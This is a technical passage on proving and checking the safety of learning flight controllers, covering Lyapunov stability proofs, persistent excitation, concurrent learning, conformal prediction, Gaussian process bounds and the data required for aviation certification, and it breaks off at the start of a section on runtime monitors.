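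### A Lyapunov proof for a neural flight controller

For a full controller, the error has many components that affect each other, and one can grow while another shrinks. A Lyapunov function combines them into a single non-negative number V. Liu and colleagues distinguish several properties that such a function can help prove. A system is stable if solutions that start close together stay close, asymptotically stable if nearby solutions also converge to the desired one, and globally asymptotically stable if solutions converge from every starting point. With noise and an imperfect network, the error usually can't reach zero, so theorems for neural flight control normally prove that it stays bounded.

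*Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (Rysdyk and Calise, 2005) gives such a proof for a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors tilt to switch between hovering and forward flight. The controller inverts an approximate model of the aircraft to find the control movements for a desired acceleration. Errors in the model make the actual acceleration differ from the desired one, and a neural network learns to cancel the difference. The proof for the pitch axis uses two tracking variables and some matrix algebra, but a version with one tracking variable has the same steps.

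The tracking error e is the reference value minus the actual state x. Conventional feedback reduces it at a rate k, and the network's mistakes disturb it:

de/dt = −ke + w̃·β(x) − ε

β(x) contains the outputs of the network's basis functions, and w̃ = ŵ − w is the difference between the current weights and the ideal ones. The term ε includes whatever the network could not cancel even with ideal weights, as well as gusts and other disturbances. The hypothesis is that |ε| ≤ ε̄ as long as x stays in some bounded set.

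The candidate function adds up the two kinds of error:

V = e²/2 + |w̃|²/(2γ)

If the ideal weights are constant, which means that the aircraft is not changing, the rate of change of V is

dV/dt = −ke² + e w̃·β − eε + w̃·(dŵ/dt)/γ

The term e w̃·β is the difficult one, because nobody knows w̃ or its sign. The update law dŵ/dt = −γeβ makes the last term cancel it exactly, and it uses only e and β, which the controller can compute. What remains is

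dV/dt ≤ −|e| (k|e| − ε̄)

so V falls whenever the tracking error is larger than ε̄/k.

This still leaves the weights free to drift. When |e| is below ε̄/k, V may rise, and nothing in the inequality stops w̃ from growing, as happened with the small learner. Rysdyk and Calise therefore add a term called e-modification, which pulls the weights back towards preset values in proportion to the size of the tracking error. With preset values of zero, the law becomes

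dŵ/dt = −γ(eβ + λ|e|ŵ)

If the total size of the ideal weights is at most W, V can't rise when either |e| exceeds (ε̄ + λW²/4)/k or |w̃| exceeds W/2 + √(W²/4 + ε̄/λ). For k = 2, ε̄ = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and W = 2, these thresholds are 0.1 and 2.41.

The ultimate bound on the tracking error is larger than 0.1, because inside these thresholds the weight error can fall while the tracking error rises. The smallest level of V that encloses the whole region allows a tracking error of up to

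√(0.1² + 2.41²/γ)

which is 0.77 for a learning gain of 10 and 0.26 for a gain of 100. On paper, faster learning gives a tighter bound.

A network whose hidden layer also learns needs more work because its output is no longer proportional to the weight error. Rysdyk and Calise linearise the output around the current weights, bound the remainder and add another stabilising term to the command. In their tiltrotor simulations, the two types of network performed similarly.

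### The numbers and signs that the proof needs

The cancellation works only if the direction in which the controller's commands act is known. Otherwise, the update may add to the difficult term instead of cancelling it. Rysdyk and Calise state this requirement slightly differently. The network's output changes the command, which changes the model error that the network has to cancel. They assume that this loop is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution.

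If a single surface has true effectiveness b and the model assumes b̂, a desired acceleration ν produces (b/b̂)ν. The error is (b/b̂ − 1)ν, so the loop is a contraction only if b/b̂ lies strictly between 0 and 2. A surface that has lost 90 percent of its effectiveness satisfies this condition. The condition fails if the surface has broken off, acts in reverse or is more than twice as effective as the model assumes, and no restriction on the sensor data would help.

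The proof also uses W and ε̄, which describe a network that nobody has found yet. Chowdhary and Johnson explain in *Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network based Long Term Learning Adaptive Flight Controller* that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any smooth function on a bounded set as closely as desired. This theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them. Engineers can estimate W and ε̄ in simulation for foreseen failures, but not for unforeseen ones. In the unforeseen cases, the proof supports the claim that the error is bounded but doesn't provide a number that a certification authority could compare with a requirement.

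### Keeping the state where the network is accurate

The argument so far looks circular. The bound on ε holds only while x stays in the set where the network can approximate the model error. But x stays in that set only if the tracking error stays small, and the proof that the tracking error stays small uses the bound on ε.

The standard fix is to choose a level c such that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the set and V can't rise when it equals c. Suppose the flight starts with V below c and later crosses that level. Up to the moment of crossing, x was inside the set, so the bound on ε held. V therefore couldn't rise at c, so the crossing is impossible.

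The proof needs bounded commands to keep x in the range where the network approximates well. In the example with a gain of 100, the tracking error stays within 0.26, so if the network approximates well for x between −1 and 1, the reference must stay between −0.74 and 0.74. With a gain of 10, the reference would have to stay between −0.23 and 0.23. Rysdyk and Calise's theorem also requires bounded commands, and they show that the theorem holds for a smaller set of errors when the commands are larger. They can limit the commands by design because the pilot's inputs pass through a filter before reaching the controller.

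A failure in flight restarts the argument, because the ideal weights jump to new values and V jumps with them. The tracking error itself can't jump, but the weight error can become large. Projection supplies the missing limit. If it keeps the size of ŵ at or below 2, and the new ideal weights are also no larger than 2, then |w̃| is at most 4 after any failure. With a gain of 100, the tracking error stays within

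√(0.26² + 4²/100) ≈ 0.48

as long as the hypotheses hold for the damaged aircraft and no second failure follows before V has fallen again. The reference would have to stay within 0.52 to leave room for this. An input-independent claim about the weights thus provides the starting condition for a data-dependent claim about the aircraft.

### Persistent excitation

None of this shows that the weights approach their ideal values. An aircraft can follow its commands well with the wrong weights if their errors happen to cancel. To rule this out, the usual hypothesis is persistent excitation. Let φ be a vector with one entry for each unknown parameter. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level α > 0 such that, in every window of T samples,

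Σ (v·φ)² ≥ α for every vector v of length 1

This means every window must contain some information about every combination of parameters. With a single parameter, the sum of φ² over each window must stay above α. The sequence k^(−1/3) does not meet this condition, even though its squares add up to infinity, because the sum of its squares over a window of fixed length eventually falls below any α.

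The data are also not informative enough when two surfaces always move together. Suppose both have an estimated effectiveness of 1, and damage reduces the first to 0.4. The measurements determine only the sum, 1.4. The small learner's rule, applied to both estimates, changes them equally, so each settles at 0.7. The controller predicts the aircraft's response correctly until the surfaces move separately. This difficulty led the F-15 engineers to estimate only 13 of the 26 derivatives in flight.

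If the data are persistently exciting and the noise is bounded, the error of a learner whose output is linear in its parameters shrinks exponentially to a level set by the noise. In a neural network, β(x) takes the place of φ, and the data must excite every weight. Rysdyk and Calise consider this very hard to achieve for all but the simplest networks.

Informative data is harder to get when the controller works well. The update is proportional to the tracking error, so learning slows as tracking improves, and in steady flight β(x) barely changes. Jacklin and colleagues' smoothly flying controller is an example. Chowdhary and Johnson describe a similar effect during manoeuvres, where a network trained only on current data fits the model error locally and has to learn it again when the aircraft repeats the manoeuvre.

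Designers can add small deliberate movements, but halving the estimation error bound N/|φ| requires movements twice as large. With N = 0.05, an error bound of 0.1 needs movements of 0.5. These movements disturb the flight path, wear out the actuators, load the structure and use up some of the control range that a damaged aircraft may need to stay in the air.

### Learning from recorded data

Concurrent learning avoids the need for continual excitation by storing informative samples and training on them alongside the current one. Chowdhary and Johnson point out that an update from one sample can change the weights in only one direction at a time. Updates from stored samples can cover the other directions. Their method keeps the two kinds of update separate so that training on old data does not slow the response to new data. They later flew it on unmanned aircraft.

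The hypothesis becomes a test on a finite record. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (2013) states it for p unknown parameters and M recorded times as

rank(Σ YⱼᵀYⱼ) = p

where Yⱼ is the matrix that multiplies the unknown parameters at the j-th recorded time. This is weaker than persistent excitation because the aircraft only has to move enough for a finite period, after which it can fly as smoothly as it likes. Persistent excitation is also a statement about the whole future, which no computer can check, while the rank depends only on data that it already has.

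The benefit is easy to see in the small learner. With γ = 1, store one sample taken at φ = 1, and let every update also use that sample. As long as the current φ is between −1 and 1, the ultimate bound is

(4/3) N

or about 0.067 for N = 0.05. It holds even when φ is zero or fades as k^(−1/3), a sequence for which the original learner's error grew without limit.

Passing the rank test is not enough for this result. A single stored sample with φ = 0.001 passes, but noise of 0.05 in that sample would allow an error of 50. Engineers therefore have to set a minimum for the smallest singular value of the recorded matrix, so that the matrix is far from losing rank.

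Old data are a more serious problem for a controller that has to cope with failures. Suppose the stored sample was taken when θ was 1, and θ then falls to 0.4. If the current commands stay at φ = 1, the estimate settles at 0.7. If they are only 0.1, it stays at about 0.99, although without the stored sample and without noise it would eventually have reached 0.4. The rank is still full because it depends only on the commands, so the rank test can't detect that the aircraft has changed. The controller needs another way to recognise the failure and discard its records.

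Recording the data is also difficult in practice, because calculating the model error requires the aircraft's acceleration, and differentiating measured velocities to get it amplifies the noise. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* notes that acceleration is easier to estimate for stored data, because software can smooth the data using measurements from before and after the recorded moment. *Integral Concurrent Learning* (2015) removes the need for derivatives by using integrals over short periods.

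### Deep networks and unknown plants

These results mostly apply to models that are linear in their unknown parameters, such as a neural network in which only the last layer learns. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extends concurrent learning to all layers of a deep network.

Different weights can give the same network. If the output is w₁w₀x, doubling w₁ and halving w₀ leaves it unchanged, so no data could identify the two weights separately. Hart and colleagues restrict the weights to a bounded set and add a penalty on their size, so that one choice of weights is best. A penalty that is too large makes the network fit poorly.

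For a deep network, the excitation condition also changes because it concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, which depends on the current weights. According to Hart and colleagues, this dependence makes persistent excitation impossible to verify online for nonlinear systems. It also makes stored information go out of date as the network learns, so their method recomputes the record with newer weight estimates. They prove that the weights converge to a neighbourhood of their ideal values if the Jacobian satisfies an excitation condition over a finite time.

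In simulations of several systems, the method approximated the unknown function 40.5 to 73.6 percent better than the baseline, with similar tracking error and control effort. On data away from the flown trajectories, the improvements were 58.88 and 74.75 percent. Two controllers can therefore track about equally well even when one has learned the system much better. The difference would matter when the aircraft enters new conditions.

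Recorded data can also replace the model of the plant, which is the physical system under control. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, verify a neural controller with fixed weights for an unknown linear plant

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

These methods record inputs, states and next states. If the inputs and states together have full rank, the data determine A and B exactly, and the recorded values can replace them in the proof's equations. A solution to the resulting convex optimisation problem proves that the closed loop is asymptotically stable. Other versions prove that the system is safe for a fixed number of steps, or that the state can never leave a given set.

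The method assumes that the recordings are noise-free, which is a much stronger assumption than bounded noise. For the small learner, one exact sample with nonzero φ gives θ = y/φ, but with noise this estimate can be wrong by N/|φ|. Wang and colleagues also assume that the plant doesn't change, so a failure in flight would require a new recording, which takes time to collect.

### The Dynamic Cell Structure and stationary data

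The learning network in the first F-15 system needs a different kind of proof because it changes its structure as well as its weights. Jorgensen's *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (1997) introduced a version of the network that learns the aircraft's stability and control derivatives. Bruske and Sommer's *Dynamic Cell Structures* describes the original algorithm.

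Each node has a position in the space of inputs and a stored output. For every training sample, the algorithm finds the two nodes nearest to the input and strengthens the connection between them. Other connections weaken, and the algorithm deletes those that fall below a threshold. It then moves the nearest node and its connected neighbours a small fraction of the way towards the input and corrects their stored outputs. It also keeps a running total of each node's errors and occasionally adds a node between the one with the largest total and its neighbour with the next largest. To compute an output, it combines the stored outputs of the nearest node and its neighbours, giving closer nodes more weight.

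A common measure of the fit is the quantization error, the average squared distance from the data points to their nearest nodes. In a test by Bruske and Sommer with 2,000 artificial data points, this error fell to 3 percent of its initial value as the network grew from 3 nodes to 33.

A NASA process guide, *Verification and Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Applications* (2002), reports that the F-15 project planned to use a Lyapunov proof for this network. According to the guide, a reviewer should check that the Lyapunov function is smooth, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far from the equilibrium, and decreases at every step. *Lyapunov Stability Analysis of the Quantization Error for DCS Neural Networks* (Yerramalla, Cukic and Fuller, 2003) applies the theory to the quantization error. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning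 neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves that learning converges within a bounded time for this network and two simpler types. These proofs apply to stationary data, meaning that the network keeps learning from the same set of examples.

A single node shows why this hypothesis matters. If each update moves the node a tenth of the way towards the centre of a fixed cloud of data, its distance from the centre shrinks by a tenth each time and tends to zero. If the centre moves by 0.01 per update, the node ends up 0.1 behind it. A limit on the speed of the data would still give an ultimate bound on this distance, but the node could no longer converge to the centre. If the data jump, the node is suddenly far from the centre, however long it has been learning.

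An aircraft's data changes continuously whenever the aircraft accelerates or climbs, and jumps when a control surface fails. Liu and colleagues report from experiments that the network has trouble with discontinuities, very uniform data and varying sampling rates. The proofs for stationary data are still useful, because a learning algorithm that failed to converge even on fixed examples would be unsuitable for flight. For changing data, Yerramalla turned to monitoring the network while it learns.

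The proofs also concern only how well the network fits its training data. If the parameter identification supplies wrong derivatives, the network can converge to the wrong values.

### Unmodelled dynamics and time delay

The main objection to Lyapunov proofs in adaptive control is that real aircraft have dynamics that the equations leave out. Actuators take time to move, structures bend, and sensors and computers add delays. *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control* (Nguyen and Jacklin, 2010) examines how such dynamics affect neural learning laws. It cites a well-known 1985 paper by Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, which showed that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could become unstable when the system had fast dynamics missing from the model.

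A simple direct adaptive controller shows how a delay does this. Suppose the aircraft needs a constant correction w, and at each sample the controller increases its correction u by g times the remaining shortfall, w − u. If the aircraft responds at once, u converges to w for any g between 0 and 2. With g = 0.5, the shortfall halves at every sample. When the response arrives three samples late (0.15 seconds at 20 samples a second), the controller keeps correcting a shortfall it has already dealt with, and the oscillations grow if g exceeds about 0.45. With a delay of ten samples, the limit is about 0.15.

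The assumption that fails in this example is about the aircraft. A more accurate sensor would not help, because the example has no noise. The example also reverses the advice from the Lyapunov bound, where a higher learning gain always looked better.

Treating the missing dynamics as part of the bounded disturbance ε does not solve the problem either. The error from a slow actuator grows with the speed of the commands, and the commands depend on what the controller has learned. Engineers could assume a bound on this error only after showing that the commands stay moderate.

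Dead zones, projection and e-modification reduce the danger by keeping the weights from drifting towards values that produce violent commands, but they don't remove the delay from the loop. With g = 0.5 and a three-sample delay, projection limits the size of the oscillations but doesn't stop them. Rysdyk and Calise name robustness to actuator dynamics and limits as an important improvement to make.

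They also recommend pseudo-control hedging, as do Chowdhary and Johnson, for cases where actuators can't carry out the controller's commands. Suppose the controller commands 10 degrees and the surface reaches only 6. Without hedging, the network would adapt to the shortfall in the aircraft's response as if the surface had lost effectiveness. Hedging computes the missing acceleration from the actuator's measured or estimated position and subtracts it from the reference, so the shortfall no longer appears as a tracking error. This works for known actuator limits, but it can't remove the effects of dynamics the designers didn't model.

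L1 adaptive control, which Chowdhary and Johnson attribute to Cao, Hovakimyan and others, addresses the conflict between fast learning and robustness. It lets the estimates change quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter, which removes fast variations. In the delay example, suppose the controller instantly estimates the required correction as the observed shortfall plus its current correction, then moves its current correction a fraction c of the way towards that estimate. The change in u is then c times the shortfall, so the limit of 0.45 applies to c rather than to the speed of learning. Designers can choose c for the longest delay they expect and still use a very fast estimator.

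In this simple example, a controller with an instant estimator is the same as an ordinary integral controller with a constant gain c, so the learning adds nothing. The filter also slows good corrections. With c = 0.1, the controller tolerates a delay of ten samples, but even with no delay it needs about 22 samples, or just over a second, to make 90 percent of a correction after a failure. An engineer choosing c has to weigh the longest delay the aircraft might have against how long it can fly safely without the full correction.

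## Statistical guarantees and what they assume about the data

A statistical guarantee allows a small rate of errors but can give much tighter bounds, as it did for the small learner when the noise was independent as well as bounded. Such a guarantee is data-dependent, but it assumes something about the probability distribution that produces the data, and that distribution can't be determined from a single flight.

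### From independent samples to arbitrary data

The strongest common assumption is that the samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Van Wesel and Goodloe put it first among machine learning's assumptions about data in their 2017 NASA report, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They consider it always invalid to some degree, because operational data rarely have the same distribution as the training data. Flight data also violate independence, since two pitch-rate readings taken 0.05 seconds apart are almost equal.

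Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed samples, because it requires only that every ordering of the samples is equally probable. Suppose a sensor has a fixed but unknown offset plus independent noise with the same distribution for every reading. The readings are not independent, because each one gives some information about the offset and therefore about the others, but they are exchangeable because their order carries no information.

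Under bounded drift, the distribution may change only by a limited amount. The weakest option is to assume nothing about the data, which allows arbitrary sequences, including those an adversary picks to cause mistakes. Van Wesel and Goodloe also list adversarial behaviour, along with two assumptions about the function to be learned: proximity, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs, and smoothness, which rules out abrupt changes in the output.

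According to van Wesel and Goodloe, independence, identical distribution and proximity are difficult to verify statistically, even offline with the complete data set. Simple properties such as the range of a variable are easier to check.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a known error rate. Suppose a frozen model predicts the next pitch rate, and engineers want an interval that contains the measured value 95 percent of the time. They collect 99 calibration samples not used in training and compute a score for each, the absolute difference between prediction and measurement. If the 95th smallest score is 0.3 degrees per second, the interval for each new prediction extends 0.3 degrees per second on either side.

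If the 99 old scores and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (Ties don't matter if the scores are continuous.) In 95 of these 100 cases it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, so the interval contains the measurement. With n calibration samples and an error rate α, the position to use is

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The model doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one has larger scores and therefore wider intervals.

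The smallest usable error rate is 1/(n + 1), or 1 percent for 99 samples. At any lower rate, k exceeds n, so no calibration score is large enough and the interval becomes infinite. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1 percent allows an average of 720 misses an hour. A miss means that the interval didn't contain the true value, and it doesn't necessarily endanger the aircraft.

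The 95 percent is an average over both the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn and the situations in which the controller makes decisions. With 99 calibration samples, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If 1 percent of decisions fall in emergencies, the intervals can miss the true value in every emergency and still meet the guarantee, provided they cover it in 96 percent of the other decisions.

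### Whole flights as samples

Whole flights may be exchangeable even though successive measurements within one flight are not. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system that warns test pilots to abort a manoeuvre. Each simulated run draws new values for the aircraft's uncertain parameters, and the pilot applies full rudder one way for a second and then the other way. A run is unsafe if the lateral acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A linear model predicts the state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three outputs. The system then compares that prediction with stored examples of safe and unsafe runs, and conformal calibration sets the threshold for an alert.

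The guarantee limits the fraction of unsafe runs that get no alert at least 0.25 seconds in advance. Feldman and colleagues built the system ten times, each time from 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest limit they could choose was 1/51, or about 2 percent.

Exchangeability is credible here because a computer drew the parameters of every run from one distribution. The guarantee holds for a real aircraft only if its parameters are like another draw from that distribution. The simulation also stops at the failure and doesn't model what the pilot does after an alert, so the alerts cannot affect the data.

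A bound over a whole manoeuvre can instead be obtained by adding up the error rates of its steps. For a total error rate of 1 percent over 600 decisions (30 seconds), each decision can have an error rate of at most 1/60,000, which requires 59,999 calibration samples. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) takes this approach for a flapping-wing drone. A neural network, frozen after training, converts the drone's state into variables that evolve almost linearly. The conformal bounds cover the errors in predicting those variables and in converting them back to the drone's state.

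In flight, the drone tracked circles with a radius of 0.5 metres, and its tracking error always stayed below the computed bound, but the bound was loose. The conversion error had a calibrated limit of 0.469 and enters the formula twice, which adds about 0.94 to the bound, measured in a state that combines positions in metres with the entries of a rotation matrix. The calibration runs came from a second neural network that imitated the drone, so exchangeability holds only if simulated and real errors behave alike. Hirano and Tsukamoto warn that the guarantee applies only within the calibration distribution and could be invalidated by large unfamiliar disturbances or hardware degradation, which are the conditions for which NASA developed learning controllers.

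### How feedback breaks exchangeability

Suppose the small learner has stopped learning at θ̂ = 1, while the true θ is 0.4 and the noise never exceeds 0.05. Engineers calibrate in gentle flight, with every command at φ = 0.1. The model is wrong by 0.06 plus or minus the noise, so no score exceeds 0.11. A controller designed to fly bolder manoeuvres when the margin is this small then commands φ = 1. The prediction error is at least 0.55, and the interval misses every time, although neither the aircraft nor the sensor has changed. The large scores always come after the small ones, so the possible orderings of the scores are not equally probable.

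If the controller also learns, each update alters the predictions, so the old scores no longer describe the new errors.

One remedy is to reweight the calibration samples according to how much more often each input occurs in flight than in calibration. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that this requires the ratio of the two frequencies to be known or very accurately estimated, and the relation between input and output to stay the same. In the example, no calibration sample has φ = 1, so no weights can help. A control surface failure also changes the relation between input and output. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes extensions to data that depend on earlier decisions, but notes that the weights are hard to compute in practice, particularly with many variables.

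Other methods assume a limit on the shift. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee over to an updated controller by calculating the worst shift the update could cause. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the inputs into regions and limits how much the error can vary within each. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with surroundings that react to the controller, such as other vehicles. It alternates between recalibrating and changing the controller until the data stop shifting, and its analysis assumes that the calibration responds smoothly to changes in the data.

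Small changes add up quickly in a controller that updates 40 times a second. If each update changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0001, the total change after a minute can reach 0.24, which would reduce a 95 percent guarantee to 71 percent.

### A drone that retrains its network in flight

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a controller that learns while flying. The controller uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the drone keeps its required distance from an obstacle. At each step, it considers the commands that keep h from becoming negative and chooses the one closest to the desired command. This calculation needs a model of the drone, and wind makes the standard model wrong. A neural network learns to correct the model's error from recent flight data, and a conformal margin bounds the error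 that remains. The controller assumes the worst error within that margin.

In the simulations, the software ran the controller 100 times a second, recomputed the margin 10 times a second, and retrained the network twice a second. After each retraining, the software empties the calibration set and refills it with data that the new network has not seen. It also gives recent samples more weight so that the margin follows changes in the wind.

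For the physical test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles while three fans produced a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The drone had to stay at least 1 metre from each obstacle's centre, and the conformal level was 90 percent. Pan and colleagues report averages over five trials:

| Controller | Time spent too close | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 |
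| Earlier adaptive method, two versions | 53% | 0.06 |
| Learning online, first training after 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 |
| Learning online, first training after 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Trained beforehand, first stage | 0.41% | 0.14 |
| Trained beforehand, second stage | 1.38% | 0.12 |

The new controllers were far safer than the earlier adaptive method. The learning versions flew the drone closer to the obstacles than the robust controller did, but with more violations. Five trials are too few to rank the learning versions against each other.

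The experiments do not fully support the paper's claim that safety is guaranteed at all times. The 90 percent level applies to a single prediction. If misses were independent, the chance of making 100 predictions without a miss would be about 1 in 38,000. Real misses cluster, and many are harmless. In the simulations, for example, the controller never came too close in any trial, even though the level was only 60 percent.

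Giving recent samples more weight doesn't restore the guarantee for every possible drift either. If the wind doubles after the last calibration sample, all the scores reflect the old wind, whatever their weights. Discounting older samples also limits how low an error rate can be guaranteed. If each sample counts 1 percent less than the next, even an unlimited record can't guarantee an error rate below 1 percent. In simulation, coverage started too low and reached the intended level only after about ten seconds of data, and a damaged aircraft may not have that long.

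The true error of the drone's model can't be measured directly, so Pan and colleagues estimated it in the flights from differences between successive states. The validity of the resulting margin depends on the quality of that estimate. They also prove a bound that avoids the estimate, but it requires Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how fast a function can change. For one simulated disturbance, using this bound increased the average distance to the obstacle from 0.16 to 1.10.

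### Long-run averages for arbitrary data

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduce, needs no hypothesis about the data. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working value αₜ and corrects that value after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval, while a success narrows it slightly. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. These two rules keep αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ for every data sequence, much as projection keeps a weight in its range. Adding up the updates over T predictions then gives

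|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

The right-hand side tends to zero as T grows, so the long-run miss rate is α whatever the input data, even if feedback affects the data. But this guarantee covers only the average miss rate. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in experiments on stock-market volatility, and α = α₁ = 0.01, the bound is 199/T. At 20 predictions a second, the bound is still almost 1 after ten seconds, so it doesn't rule out any miss rate over that period.

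Prediction intervals can fail throughout a single manoeuvre even when the average miss rate is correct. If the calibration scores come from turbulent air and the aircraft then flies in calm air for about eight minutes without a miss, αₜ rises from 0.01 to 0.5. If an elevator then jams and every prediction error exceeds all the calibration scores, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00495, so about 100 consecutive misses follow over five seconds before the intervals become infinite. If the calibration scores stay the same, the method settles into a repeating cycle of 99 infinite intervals and one finite interval that misses. The miss rate over each cycle is exactly 1 percent, but none of the intervals is useful to a controller.

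Adding recent scores to the calibration set shortens such episodes. A larger γ makes the method react faster, but it also makes the intervals fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this extra fluctuation is unavoidable. Even a perfect 99 percent interval misses a random number of times, on average 720 an hour with a standard deviation of about 27. The standard deviation grows as the square root of the number of predictions. An algorithm that must keep its total number of misses closer to the target than this, for every possible data sequence, must sometimes depart from the perfect interval even when the data are independent. Gui and colleagues prove that a stricter requirement increases the rate at which these departures accumulate, while a looser one does not.

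Guarantees for shorter periods need more assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds over short time intervals, but to turn them into bounds on coverage at a particular moment, it assumes that coverage is Lipschitz in αₜ. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee that remains when the shifts are arbitrary and unknown, which applies to coverage averaged over the data stream.

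Control studies therefore still rely on tests of whole manoeuvres. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines an adaptive method with obstacle avoidance and tests the combination on a simulated planar quadrotor, using 100 random seeds. Even if none of 100 runs ended in a collision, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

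### Gaussian processes and the smoothness constant

A Gaussian process instead gives an error bound that depends on where the data are. For every input x, it returns a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and larger further away. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

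If the measurements have no noise, the true function f satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B σ(x)

where B is a limit on the norm of f, a number that measures both its size and its roughness relative to the kernel. Suppose f is an unknown aerodynamic effect and the only measurement is f(0) = 0. The prediction is then 0 everywhere, and at x = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.47. The true value there lies within 0.47 of zero if B is 1, and within 4.7 if B is 10.

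This bound avoids the problem with feedback because it holds no matter how the controller chose the inputs. When the data are noisy, standard versions add a term that is valid only if the noise has mean zero given everything that happened before and large values are rare. Any constant sensor offset, however small, violates the zero-mean condition.

Measurements can show that a proposed bound B is too small, if no function that smooth fits them. They cannot show that B is large enough, because a function with a narrow spike between two measured points can fit all the data and still have an arbitrarily large norm. Engineers therefore have to justify B from physics. This is difficult near a stall, where lift changes abruptly with angle of attack, and harder for a damaged wing that may stall at an angle nobody has measured.

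The Lipschitz constants of Pan and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Designers can limit how fast their own network's output changes by building the limit into its layers, but the corresponding constant for the wind or the damaged aircraft is outside their control, and a finite set of samples gives only a lower limit for it. These bounds therefore depend heavily on the proximity and smoothness assumptions that van Wesel and Goodloe list.

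### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The error rates in these studies are far from the standard for aviation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual requirement as a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

To see what a direct demonstration would take, suppose a system has a failure probability p in each hour and the hours are independent. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

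p ≈ 3/n

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Conformal prediction still needs about a billion hours of data to guarantee an error limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so each decision can have an error rate of at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. With n calibration samples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so it needs about 72 trillion samples, which take that long to collect at 20 a second. If each sample is instead a whole one-hour flight, it needs a billion flights.

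Simulation produces samples faster, but existing studies are still many orders of magnitude short. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict whether a system would reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. One of the three systems was a quadcopter controller with seven variables. The best network for each system wrongly predicted safety at a rate of 0 to 0.0007. The test sets had at most 20,000 samples, so even zero such errors supports only an upper limit of about 0.00015. Phan and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing these errors by all samples rather than by the unsafe ones alone. If one state in 100 is unsafe, a rate of 0.0007 means that the network misses 7 percent of the unsafe states.

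The samples were independent because a computer drew them uniformly from the state space. An aircraft doesn't visit states uniformly, and the 3/n rule assumes that the test hours are independent draws from the conditions of future service. That assumption is harder to defend for a learning controller whose weights carry over from one hour to the next.

Mathematical proofs don't require billions of samples, but their assumptions must still hold often enough to meet the target failure rate. Suppose a theorem shows that the aircraft is safe whenever the noise stays below N, and the noise exceeds N once in a million hours. The theorem then supports a failure rate of one in a million hours, a thousand times the target, unless engineers can show separately that the aircraft nearly always survives when the noise exceeds N.

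## Checking the assumptions during flight

The assumptions behind a theorem about a learning controller can fail in mid-flight without anyone on board knowing. For example, the noise may rise above the assumed bound N. A runtime monitor is software that checks for such failures during operation. It tests an assumption about the data by calculating a value from the data received so far, and it raises an alarm when that value passes a set limit.

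### What software can observe

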